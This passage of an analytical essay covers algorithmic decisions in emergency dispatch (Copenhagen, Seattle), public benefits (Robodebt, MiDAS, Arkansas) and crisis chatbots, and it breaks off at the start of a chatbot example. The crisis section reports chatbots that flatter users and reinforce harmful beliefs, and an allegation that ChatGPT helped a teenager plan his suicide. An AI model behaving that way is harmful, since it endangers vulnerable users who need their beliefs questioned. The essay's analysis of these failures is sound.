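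Dispatchers also missed 22 cardiac arrests even though a correct alert was on the screen. False alarms probably explain much of this. Fewer than one call in 100 concerned a cardiac arrest, so even a fairly accurate model was wrong in more than four out of five alerts. Most flags in the million-call example were false for the same reason.

When a dispatcher and the model disagreed about a flagged call, the model was right only about one time in 29. Across both groups, dispatchers gave 1,519 of the wrongly flagged calls less than the full cardiac-arrest response, and they failed to recognize 54 of the real arrests. Few people would keep paying attention to a warning with that record.

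Even so, accepting every alert might have been the better policy. It would have required 1,519 more ambulances (2.7%), or about 28 for each additional arrest recognized. A one-in-29 chance of an arrest is about 3.4%, well above the 1% threshold for sending help in the earlier cost example but below the 9% threshold that applied when ambulances were scarce. The right policy could therefore change from one night to the next. This comparison is rough because recognizing an arrest doesn't guarantee that the patient survives, and some of the 54 patients may have received an urgent ambulance anyway. But a dispatcher who has just handled 20 false alarms is badly placed to make this calculation, so the service should make it for her and tell her when she may overrule an alert.

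Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have given dispatchers more training. They also suspect that dispatchers learned from the alerts and then did better on calls where the alert was hidden, which would make the measured benefit smaller than the real one. Practice calls, perhaps with AI-simulated callers, could show dispatchers what a correct alert looks like on a call that sounds harmless.

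### Seattle's prompts

Seattle's software can lower the priority of a call, whereas a Copenhagen alert could only raise it. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reported that the city's Fire Department has used live prompts from Corti, the Danish company behind the Copenhagen model, since December 2023. The software analyzes every 911 medical call and suggests that dispatchers transfer some callers to a nurse line in Texas run by American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor. The nurses can give advice, arrange virtual care, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. Ambulances they order are exempt from the city standards that normally require prompt arrival.

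There is a good case for a nurse line because it keeps crews free for serious calls. Fire chief Harold Scoggins defended the system by pointing to "a rapidly rising call load" and a limited number of crews, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). Many callers with minor problems may also prefer a clinic to an emergency room.

It is much less clear that the prompts send the right people to the nurse line. Corti announced in 2024 that the prompts had increased transfers to it by 50%, which the Fire Department corrected to 32% in May 2026. Either increase could mean that dispatchers have stopped sending ambulances to people who don't need them, or that they have begun accepting prompts without much thought. To find out which, the city would have to know what happened to the additional callers, and the department told Beekman that it had no outcome measures to share.

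Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent in using the nurse line. He told a symposium in 2025 that this hadn't happened. He nevertheless considered the system validated and said the next step was to turn it on for more serious calls. Extending it before anyone has published outcomes for minor calls seems premature.

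The department's main defense is that dispatchers make every decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. It also calls its approach conservative. It first used Corti's AI only to check completed calls, of which its staff could review only a small share, and it has limited the live prompts to the nurse line. Checking completed calls is a low-risk way to begin. But a dispatcher's authority protects callers only if she rejects wrong prompts, and without outcome data nobody outside the department can judge how often dispatchers do so.

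Corti advertised its work in Seattle, and The Urbanist mentioned a Fire Department test of Corti in an account of the city's AI pilots. But the department did not tell 911 callers about the tool, and the city never assessed it under its surveillance ordinance. The city did review the department's older dispatch software, which recommends what kind of unit to send (Garcia and Jones, 2022, *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*). Callers who object to the AI can't go elsewhere. The law professor Ryan Calo told Beekman, "When you're calling 911, you're doing it because you have to."

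According to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*, a city technology officer warned the department in a 2019 memo that biased AI could affect life-or-death decisions. She recommended safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public, but apparently almost nothing was done about them. Her memo covered bias based on accent, disability and race, EMS1 reported in November 2026, and experts have called on the department to suspend the prompts until a public evaluation is complete.

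Accents are a greater concern in Seattle than they were in Copenhagen because Seattle's software can recommend diverting a caller. If Copenhagen's software had missed the words "chest pain" because of an unfamiliar accent, the worst result would have been a missing alert, and the dispatcher would have judged the call without its help. In Seattle, the remaining words might sound like a minor complaint and trigger a prompt to divert the caller. Scoggins has said the prompts also depend on pace and tone, so people who stay unusually calm or whose disability affects their speech could face a similar risk. No published evidence shows whether this has happened.

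### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

Some Copenhagen dispatchers missed cardiac arrests despite an alert. The opposite mistake, often called *automation bias*, is to follow software's advice when one could have recognized that it was wrong. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias by having 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists were about 80% accurate when the suggestion was right and 20% accurate when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to 45%. There is little reason to expect dispatchers to be immune, because they have to decide during a conversation, while radiologists can look at an image again.

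Dispatch centers had a version of this problem before AI. The Columbian's *Former Seattle 911 manager says he warned city about deadly dispatch problem* describes warnings attached to addresses in the city, some based on incomplete or outdated information about the people there. The former manager argued that such warnings can needlessly delay medical help and lead police to expect a danger that doesn't exist. A crew that waits outside because of an outdated warning is following bad advice, even though AI didn't produce it.

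Better software reduces one of these mistakes and can increase the other. Suppose a model gives the right advice on 99% of routine calls but on only half of unusual ones, and that 10 calls in every 1,000 are unusual. It then makes about 15 mistakes per 1,000 calls, 5 of them on the 10 unusual calls. A dispatcher who has seen it get more than 98% of calls right will reasonably stop checking its advice. She will then follow bad advice on about half of the unusual calls, where callers most need her to think for herself.

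The share of prompts that dispatchers reject is a poor measure of whether they are paying attention. A rejection rate of 10% might mean that they catch every wrong prompt, or that they reject prompts roughly at random. A center needs to count separately how often its dispatchers accept correct prompts and how often they accept wrong ones. That requires finding out later which prompts were correct, as the Copenhagen researchers did by checking calls against a national register of cardiac arrests.

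The timing of the advice probably also matters. If the dispatcher enters her own rating before the software displays its prompt, she has to form a judgment, and the center gets a record of what she would have done alone. This takes a few seconds, which is acceptable when the prompt is about a nurse line but much less so when it warns of a cardiac arrest. A simpler safeguard is to let the software raise a call's priority by itself but require a dispatcher to give a reason before anyone lowers it.

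### How a diversion becomes a refusal that nobody records

On April 8, 2022, Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old Seattle woman, called 911 with severe knee pain, and a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. She told the nurse that she was trapped in bed and could not walk, eat, drink or reach the bathroom. The nurse ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours, but the ambulance took more than ten hours to arrive. By then Hogan was not answering her phone, and the crew left after three minutes. Her body was found in her apartment six weeks later (Beekman, *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman’s 10-hour ambulance wait*, 2026).

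AI prompts played no part in this case, because the department introduced them about 20 months later. *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated OECD entry in an incident database, incorrectly links the prompts to a wrongful death lawsuit. The case is relevant because the prompts now send more callers into the same arrangement.

Nobody refused Hogan. The dispatcher transferred her to a nurse, who ordered an ambulance, and it eventually came. That was a better handover than giving her a phone number, since a trained person spoke to her and agreed that she needed care. But for ten hours the result was the same as if the service had turned her away. The city's contract with AMR allowed the wait. Until 2022 an ambulance sent through 911 had to respond within an hour, but when the city opened the nurse line, it stopped limiting or tracking waits for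 callers who went through it.

Dispatchers also kept Hogan's first classification despite new information. She called 911 four more times that evening, and they told her to keep waiting. When she mentioned that she had congestive heart failure, one replied, "We are not going to play that game." She never spoke to a nurse again. A label such as "low priority" can lead dispatchers to mistake later calls for impatience, when a repeat call often means that the patient is getting worse or that the first assessment was wrong. It would be better for dispatchers to assess each repeat call before looking at the earlier rating. Software could help by alerting them whenever a diverted caller rings back.

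Hogan's estate sued the city and AMR. The defendants' lawyers argued that no one had shown that the delay caused her death, and pointed to calls made from her phone about two days later. There was no autopsy, and the medical examiner gave heart disease as the probable cause. The estate's experts replied that lying immobile for hours had probably made her heart problems worse. Judge David Keenan found that the city had owed her a duty of care and declined to rule out that it was responsible for its contractor's actions. In the summer of 2026 the estate dropped its claim against the city and, within hours, settled with AMR on confidential terms, so no jury decided whether the delay had killed her.

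Leaving diverted callers out of the statistics can also make a service look better as it diverts more people. Suppose 1,000 people call for an ambulance and 900 of them get one within an hour, a success rate of 90%. The center then diverts 100 callers, 60 of whom would have waited longer than an hour. Of the 900 who remain, 860 get an ambulance on time, and the rate rises to almost 96% although no ambulance arrives any sooner. A manager who trusts that figure has an incentive to divert more callers. Timing every wait from the first 911 call, no matter who sends the ambulance, would correct the distortion.

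City council members questioned the Fire Department about AMR and the AI program in September 2026. Scoggins told them that diverted calls "are now out of our system" and that AMR was responsible for tracking them, according to *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (Beekman, 2026). Officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the AI program but did not immediately give details. Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, wants the city to track how long patients wait for ambulances ordered by nurses and to consider setting time limits, as some other cities do. AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change before the contract expires. Scoggins said the department had not yet asked AMR for a change.

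The city's dispatchers know which callers they transferred, so without changing the contract, the city could phone a random sample of those callers the next day and ask whether help came, how long it took, and whether they ended up in the hospital. It would also need to follow up on people who did not answer, since Hogan would have been one of them.

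## Public benefits: what happens to payments while an unusual case waits

A wrong decision on an emergency call can kill within minutes, but in a benefits office the harm usually builds over days or weeks, as a missed payment leaves the claimant without food, then behind on rent, then perhaps facing an eviction notice. Staff therefore have more time to review an unusual case, but often only if the claimant knows that something has gone wrong. A 911 caller can see that no ambulance has come, whereas a claimant whose payment shrinks may not know that software made the decision or which records it used.

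While a case waits, the office either keeps paying or stops. Its *default* is whichever it does without a fresh decision, the benefits version of a fallback action. Continuing to pay is a provisional action, since the office can stop later and try to recover the money. Stopping is harder to reverse, because back pay doesn't replace meals a family has already missed.

### A claim, step by step

Suppose the storm that caused the blackout also flooded a man's basement apartment. He receives food aid and works irregular hours as a cleaner. The flood destroyed his payslips, and for the next month he earns more than usual by clearing debris for an app that pays by the job. His claim goes through six steps.

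1. *Data matching.* Software compares the income he reported with records from employers or the tax office. The app's payments may appear there as one lump sum, or not at all.
2. *Risk flag.* A rule or model scores the mismatch. If its designers had steady wages in mind, a burst of earnings looks like concealment.
3. *Notice.* The office writes to ask for an explanation. He is staying with his sister, and the letter goes to the flooded apartment.
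4. *Deadline.* He has, say, ten days to reply, whether or not he has seen the letter.
5. *Decision.* When the ten days are up, the software records that he failed to respond and stops the payment. A reply without payslips might not have helped, if the online form accepts only uploaded documents.
6. *Appeal.* Once he notices the missing payment, he can ask for a hearing. Whether he eats normally in the meantime depends on the default.

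He can lose his food aid even if no step malfunctions. A better detector of out-of-distribution cases wouldn't necessarily help him, because flagging his case starts a time limit, whereas flagging a call on an emergency line brings it extra attention.

Under the rules of Medicaid, the US health coverage program for people with low incomes, states must have a way to accept a person's own word when documents are not reasonably available, for example after a natural disaster. This applies to most points other than citizenship and immigration status. It helps only if someone learns about the disaster. A fixed question on the form, such as "Has anything happened that makes it hard to send these documents?", would be enough in such a case.

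A sudden change in how people earn is harder to handle because it affects many claims at once. In spring 2020, the US Congress extended unemployment benefits to gig workers and other self-employed people. States get their wage records from employers, so they often had no records to check these claims against. An office that treated missing records as suspicious would have flagged a large share of the people Congress meant to help.

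### Why the default can matter more than the model

Suppose software flags 10,000 people receiving a benefit, and staff take eight weeks to review each case. The table compares two models and two defaults.

| Share of flags that are right | If payments stop: weeks that eligible people go unpaid | If payments continue: weeks that the office pays ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24,000 | 56,000 |
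| 90% | 8,000 | 72,000 |

If payments stop during review, the better model prevents two-thirds of the wrongly missed payments. Continuing to pay during review prevents all of them, even with the worse model. However, the office then makes tens of thousands of weeks of payments to people who don't qualify, some of which it can recover.

The better default depends on how much harm each mistake does. If wrongly withholding a week's payment does ten times as much harm as wrongly making one, stopping payment minimizes expected harm only when a flag is more than about 91% likely to be right. An agency that has never measured how often its flags are right cannot know whether they meet that standard.

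### Robodebt in Australia

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had received too much social security. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how software took a person's annual employment income from tax records, divided it equally among 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

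This check is reasonable for someone with a steady job. But a student might earn A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. The software averages her A$20,800 over the whole year, which gives A$800 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. If every extra dollar of income reduces the benefit by 50 cents, the software calculates a debt of A$5,200 that she does not owe.

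She then had to explain the discrepancy. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), anyone who failed to do so automatically became a debtor, and the government could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. Recipients therefore had to disprove the debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that this often meant finding payslips and bank statements from years earlier, even though the department had the power to demand them itself.

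Irregular earnings, unusual only by the formula's standards, are common among people who move on and off benefits. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, told ANU Reporter (*Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*) that he had warned about the averaging in 2017 and had thought then that officials could not possibly be doing it.

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each. It later promised refunds and agreed to pay a further A$112 million. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, found that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal," a finding Prime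 Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In June 2026 the court approved a new settlement with A$475 million in compensation, partly because the inquiry had uncovered new evidence.

Several safeguards failed. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The national ombudsman investigated in 2017 and found the system consistent with law and policy, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission has since concluded that a senior official intentionally misled that investigation. The commission also found that another official had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet.

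Appeals helped only some individuals, because the government kept using averaging even though a tribunal repeatedly rejected it as proof of a debt. When a clerk makes a mistake on one claim, an appeal can correct it. When the mistake is in the software, each successful appeal is also evidence about everybody else's case, and somebody has to be responsible for acting on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials. It also recommended that the agency not pursue a disputed debt unless the law expressly allows it.

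### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in 2013. According to Bridge Michigan, the state designed it to find fraud and to operate without human oversight. Claimants described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit that reached a federal appeals court in 2019. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If no answer arrived within ten days, it recorded a finding of fraud, which could carry a penalty of four times the disputed amount.

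Failing to reply therefore had harsher consequences than in Australia, because MiDAS treated people who did not reply as having lied, while Robodebt treated them as having been overpaid. To clear themselves, claimants had to show that they had been entitled to the money or had made an honest mistake, sometimes years after they had stopped claiming.

The Associated Press (2017) reported that a review found 93% of the computer system's fraud findings were wrong. With the illustrative costs above, stopping a payment requires a flag that is at least 91% likely to be right, and these were right about 7% of the time. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency was reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015 and had reversed 47.5% of those it had re-examined so far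 that year, so only about half held up.

State auditors published at least five critical reports on Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency between 2011 and January 2017, though these also covered many other problems. Michigan congressman Sander Levin said that issuing fully automated fraud findings for so long had violated federal law and was "completely reckless" (Michigan Public, 2016). In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state settled the class action for $20 million that fall, when some claimants had been waiting about seven years.

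### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

Arkansas used software to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. For about 17 years, a state nurse had visited each person and used her professional judgment. From January 2016, according to the state supreme court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the nurse instead completed a 286-question assessment. An algorithm used the answers to place the person in one of 23 tiers, which ranged from 6 to 81 hours of care a week. The nurse could not change the tier.

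Seven people with severe disabilities sued. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with every activity of daily life, had his care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, had hers cut from 40 to 19. She testified that she had sat in soiled clothing and gone without food because she could not prepare meals.

Here the algorithm's number took effect by default. To challenge it, a person had to show that a tier was wrong without being told how the software had chosen it. Some numbers were plainly wrong. Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that the software had not properly accounted for cerebral palsy, an error that affected hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours.

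The state had a serious reason for wanting a formula, because nurses' judgments vary and two people with the same needs should get the same care. According to the plaintiffs' own brief, which cites state data up to May 2016, 47% of people lost hours and 43% gained them. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* says federal officials had approved the program on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer for people in a later case, told KHOZ in *Lawsuit for in-home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues* that the reliance on algorithms grew out of an effort to save money, and the state may have had both motives.

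But consistency in typical cases did not require taking away the nurse's authority in unusual ones. She was in the room and could see needs that the 286 questions missed, but she could not act on them. Involving a human gives little protection if that person cannot change the result.

In May 2018 a state judge barred the algorithm because the agency had not properly told the public about the change, without ruling on the algorithm's accuracy. Arkansas then had no approved way to assign hours. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*, a federal Medicaid official told the state that it could not go back to nurses' discretion. An agency that automates a decision should therefore get a manual fallback approved along with the software.

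### The right to a hearing before payments stop

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking property without due process of law, and courts treat a benefit that someone already receives as a form of property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), people on welfare in New York City challenged a procedure that gave them a hearing only after their payments had stopped. The Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first. Someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while the case continues, which also makes the case harder to fight. The Court also required adequate notice of the reasons, a chance for the recipient to speak and to question hostile witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker.

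Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, predicted that if governments could not easily remove people from welfare, they would investigate applicants for longer before admitting them, leaving needy people with nothing while they waited. His warning still applies to any rule that protects current recipients better than new applicants.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require a full hearing before the government ended Social Security disability benefits. It set out three factors to weigh:

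- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of that safeguard.

The Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, that decisions rest largely on medical documents, and that a person who later wins receives back pay. This reasoning fit the facts of the case poorly. The dissent noted that George Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession after his benefits stopped.

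The *Mathews* opinion also says explicitly that procedures should suit the general run of cases, not the rare exceptions. This is a serious weakness when a case is unprecedented. A system that is right 99% of the time might easily pass the test and still fail everyone whose papers were lost in a flood.

### The Mathews factors applied to one cut-off

Ginger Elder, a disabled Arkansas woman, had received at least 30 hours of home care a week. In 2019 the state replaced an algorithm it had been barred from using with another one, and a notice dated March 15 ended her care. She said she had no services from March 25 to May 26, according to *Elder v. Gillespie* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2021).

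Medicaid rules required the state to give ten days' notice and, if she appealed in time, to continue her care until a hearing. She and two others alleged that the state's computers were programmed to cut services by the tenth day regardless of any appeal. According to *Elder v. Gillespie* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, 2022), the state conceded that it had cut off all three even though they had asked for their services to continue, but called this a mistake.

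On the private interest factor, this case is much closer to *Goldberg* than to *Mathews*. The program helps people wash, dress, eat and take medicine. Back pay, which mattered so much in *Mathews*, is nearly useless here because it can't make up for care that people have already gone without. Medicaid serves people with little money, so few of them could hire their own help.

*Risk of error and value of a safeguard.* The state eventually withdrew its decision and gave Elder about 30 hours a week again. The plaintiffs alleged that at least 30 people had appealed in time and still lost services until a lawyer stepped in. Checking for a pending appeal before the software cuts anything should prevent nearly all errors of this kind.

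*Government's interest.* Elder went without care for 62 days, or about 266 hours of care at 30 hours a week. Arkansas paid $18 an hour for a similar service in 2016, so continuing Elder's care would have cost roughly $4,800 if she had turned out to be ineligible. Federal rules let a state try to recover such costs from someone who loses the appeal. The check would take a few minutes of a clerk's time, or none if the software did it.

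All three factors favor continuing the care. The courts did not finally decide this, because the appeals court ruled only that the lawsuit could go ahead. The factors could favor the government in other cases, such as when there is good evidence that a thief is collecting benefits in someone else's name.

If an agency can recover the cost of continued care, a claimant who fears owing $4,800 may decline that care even when her case is strong. A constitutional right also protects claimants less if nobody can enforce it in time. In August 2025 the same appeals court upheld the dismissal of a Nebraska woman's suit over the notice that ended her Medicaid coverage, because she had not alleged an ongoing violation (summarized in ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*).

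### A rule against automated rejection

A simpler safeguard is to let software build a queue for human review but not let it "reject anyone on its own," a rule Nowak (2026) states for humanitarian aid in *AllotNet*. AllotNet is a small model that ranks households by need and assembles a queue within a budget. A person sets the weights, can veto the results and can ask for the reasons. Nowak trained the model on a synthetic population and compared its scores with food-consumption data from four real household surveys, but neither step shows whether the rule protects people in practice.

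A benefits office can naturally extend this by letting software approve clear cases too. Rejections need stronger proof than approvals because a wrong rejection may cause someone to lose their home, while a wrong approval costs money. Automatic approvals also free staff for the unusual cases. If software approves 8,000 of 10,000 renewals, reviewers have five times as long for each of the remaining 2,000.

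To be useful, the rule has to treat cuts, debts and expired deadlines as rejections too. Robodebt and MiDAS acted against people who had not replied, and Arkansas's software reduced care without ending it. In the flood case, the man's file would go to a caseworker when he did not reply, and the caseworker could phone him or notice that his street had flooded.

The caseworker also needs the authority and time to disagree with the system. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes newer Australian assessment programs in which even a tribunal can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again. If that is accurate, an unusual case can be reassessed indefinitely. Review by a clerk who confirms several hundred proposed rejections a day is not much better, because people readily follow software that is usually right.

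### Fraud, limited budgets and endless queues

Fraud is the most common objection to paying first and checking later, but the objection is much stronger for some programs than for others. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023) says the Royal Commission saw evidence that fraud in Australia's welfare system was "miniscule." The US Government Accountability Office estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic.

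Michigan experienced both extremes. Bridge Michigan, citing an audit, reported that the agency removed fraud controls from the system during the pandemic, after the MiDAS scandal. The agency paid $39 billion to 3.5 million people, and at least $3.9 billion of that was improper, according to its article *Michigan doled out $3.9 billion improper unemployment payments, audit says*. Improper payments include the agency's own mistakes about who qualified as well as fraud.

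These cases support treating different risks differently. Criminals who use stolen identities mostly open new claims, often many at once, so a short identity check before the first payment makes sense. If one record doesn't match for someone who has collected the same benefit for three years, stopping their payments makes much less sense. Federal Medicaid rules similarly let a state shorten the usual ten days' notice to five when it has evidence of probable fraud and has verified that evidence where possible.

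In programs such as Medicaid and food aid, the law entitles everyone who qualifies, so continuing one person's benefit doesn't directly take anything from another. But humanitarian aid and some home-care programs with limited places have fixed budgets, so every payment to someone who doesn't qualify leaves someone else without help. Nowak cites a 2026 United Nations appeal that counted 239 million people in need and planned to reach 135 million of them, which would leave 104 million without that help even if they were only ranked lower and never rejected.

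Human choice is not necessarily more accurate, either. Togo's Novissi program ranked households using mobile-phone data and missed 53% of those it was trying to reach. The government's alternative, choosing by location, would have missed 55% to 67%. A more conventional formula might have missed only about 37%, but it needed a household register that Togo lacked. When there is not enough money for everyone, the rule against automated rejection can at most ensure that a person sets the cutoff and is accountable for it.

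A queue can also deny people payments without rejecting anyone. Suppose software flags 500 new applications a week and staff can review 400. After a year, 5,200 people are waiting without payment, and the newest applicants will wait 13 weeks for a review. This is the delay that Justice Black predicted, and it falls most heavily on unusual applicants because the software approves the others.

The remedy is to set a deadline for the office as well as the claimant. If staff have not decided within, say, 30 days, a provisional payment begins. The US does something similar in Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are old or disabled. The program can pay applicants with certain severe conditions for up to six months before deciding whether they are disabled, and they don't have to repay the money merely because they are found not to be.

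### Medicaid and food aid at the end of 2026

Medicaid has a partial version of the asymmetric rule. When someone's coverage is due for renewal, the state must first check the data it holds. If the data confirm that the person still qualifies, software can renew the coverage without contacting them. If not, the state must send a form and allow time to answer, and cannot treat the failed match as proof that the person is ineligible.

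The process is weakest when nobody returns the renewal form. States resumed regular Medicaid renewals in 2023 after a pandemic pause, and over 25 million people lost coverage. KFF, a health policy research organization, found that about 69% of them lost it for procedural reasons, such as a missing form. Some of these people had other insurance or no longer qualified, but the states had not established that before ending their coverage.

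Federal officials also found that automated systems in 29 states and the District of Columbia were wrongly checking eligibility by household instead of by person. A child who plainly qualified could lose coverage because the software could not confirm a parent's income. The states had to restore coverage to nearly 500,000 people.

Medicaid's new work requirements will be a harder test. A 2025 federal law requires many adults on Medicaid to show 80 hours of work or other approved activity a month. States have until January 1, 2027 to start, though some may get extensions. They must first check the data available to them. If the data don't show that a person complies or is exempt, the person has 30 days to prove one or the other, and coverage continues during that time. A person who proves neither loses coverage by default. The man who clears debris for an app may work well over 80 hours a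 month but have no employer to report them.

Arkansas tried a similar requirement in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost coverage within months. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed the people it targeted and found that more than 95% already appeared to meet the requirement or qualify for an exemption. The main difficulty was reporting. Better data matching could spare people with ordinary jobs much of that difficulty but still leave those with unusual work to prove their hours themselves.

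Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission called for a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and published algorithms wherever agencies automate decisions. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individuals better but do little about the deeper causes of failures like Robodebt.

For food aid, US federal rules require public employees hired on merit to interview applicants and decide who is eligible, so software can prepare a decision but should not make it. But under the same 2025 law, states with high payment error rates will have to cover part of the cost of benefits, starting in fiscal year 2028 for most of them. The error rate counts overpayments and underpayments but not eligible people who were wrongly turned away, so a state trying to lower its rate has a financial reason to be strict with the claims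 it finds hardest to verify.

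## Crisis lines and chatbots: people in danger in conversation

A benefits office can keep paying someone while it looks into their case, but on a crisis line the conversation is itself the help, so ending it badly can do harm even if everything said was accurate. Many people now have that conversation with a chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. According to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), the main American crisis line, 988, received 23.3 million contacts from its launch in July 2022 to early 2026, which is roughly 120,000 a week. OpenAI's figure covers the whole world, so the two aren't directly comparable, but chatbots clearly receive a large share of these disclosures.

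### Ranking, coaching and answering

Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit whose trained volunteers answer text messages, uses AI to decide who gets a reply first. On December 1, 2017, a viral Instagram post brought it a record number of texters, one of whom wrote that they had taken an overdose. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that the software moved that message to the top of the queue. A counselor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the texter within an hour. The organization chose this success story itself, so we can't tell from it how many people the software ranks too low. But everyone in the queue still reaches a human, so a ranking error usually means a longer wait. The magazine Interconnected describes the ranking as part of the current service.

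Crisis Text Line has affiliates in Canada, the UK and Ireland, according to Open Minds. The British affiliate, Shout, opened in 2019 on Crisis Text Line's platform. It has also prioritized the texters who seem to be at highest risk, though AI's role there in 2026 is less clear.

Other software helps counselors without affecting the queue. WKBW's *A multi-year project looks at how AI can help* reports on a $2.1 million federal grant to test AI that reviews recordings of calls at Protocall, a company that answers some 988 calls. The Trevor Project, which supports LGBTQ young people, has trained counselors with a simulated texter since 2021. In both cases, the software's mistakes can affect callers only through a human, who can notice them.

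General chatbots talk directly to people in danger, but their developers have accepted a much weaker duty than crisis lines have. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the 988 line offers free, confidential support at all hours from human counselors at more than 200 centers. Crisis Text Line offers a live volunteer within minutes. No major developer of general chatbots such as ChatGPT promises that a human will answer a user in despair.

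A helpline could also let a chatbot answer first and bring in a counselor when necessary. Because helplines are short of staff and many callers hang up before anyone answers, *When AI Listens First* (2026) models this arrangement mathematically as a queue in which the AI screens and comforts callers. A helpline that adopted it would have to hold the chatbot to the helpline's own duty. Crisis Text Line (2026) wants technology to support human connection in a crisis, not replace it. It is helping to write safety standards for young people's use of AI, expected in late 2026 or early 2027.

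### Why a hotline number can fail, and why talking can too

Reaching a trained person probably helps. PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* describes a study that compared suicide deaths with the number expected from earlier trends. Deaths fell furthest below the expected number in the ten states where calls rose most after the launch. England, which had no comparable line, showed no similar change. The researchers could not rule out other causes.

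But as in the blackout call, giving out a phone number isn't a handover, because the number helps only those who use it. Someone may have chosen a chatbot because they can't face speaking aloud, or because they already tried the hotline and gave up while on hold. If the chatbot replies "I can't discuss this" and gives a number, a person who has just told somebody for the first time learns that telling someone ends the conversation.

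Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility and said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that count is right, it is good evidence that referrals alone are a weak safeguard, because the conversations continued despite them.

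Continuing the conversation can also be dangerous. *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how chatbots that flatter and adapt to a user can build strong attachment and reinforce harmful beliefs. A person who writes that their family would be better off without them needs someone to question that belief, but a model trained to please may sympathize with it instead. Safeguards become less reliable in long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. Hours spent with a chatbot can also replace time with friends.

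California's Assembly Bill 1988 is meant to deal with this by stopping the conversation. Under the version analyzed in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Companion Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot must respond kindly when a user first expresses an intent or desire to harm themselves or others. It must also display the 988 contact details and warn that a second such statement within 72 hours will suspend the conversation. If the user makes a second statement in that time, the chatbot must stop talking until a human moderator has reviewed the case. Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, which runs a crisis line, sponsored the bill, and it had passed the Assembly by May 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026).

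A pause may well interrupt a harmful spiral, and human review is better than an automatic reply. However, the board's staff noted that the bill set no time limit for the review and did not require training for the moderator. An earlier draft had limited the pause to 20 minutes. Without a limit, a user could state the danger more clearly than before and then wait all night for a reply. The warning also gives people a reason not to repeat themselves, because they know they will lose the conversation if they are honest.

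### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the man who lost his food aid after the flood opens a general-purpose chatbot at two in the morning. He asks for help with an appeal letter, then adds that it won't matter after tonight.

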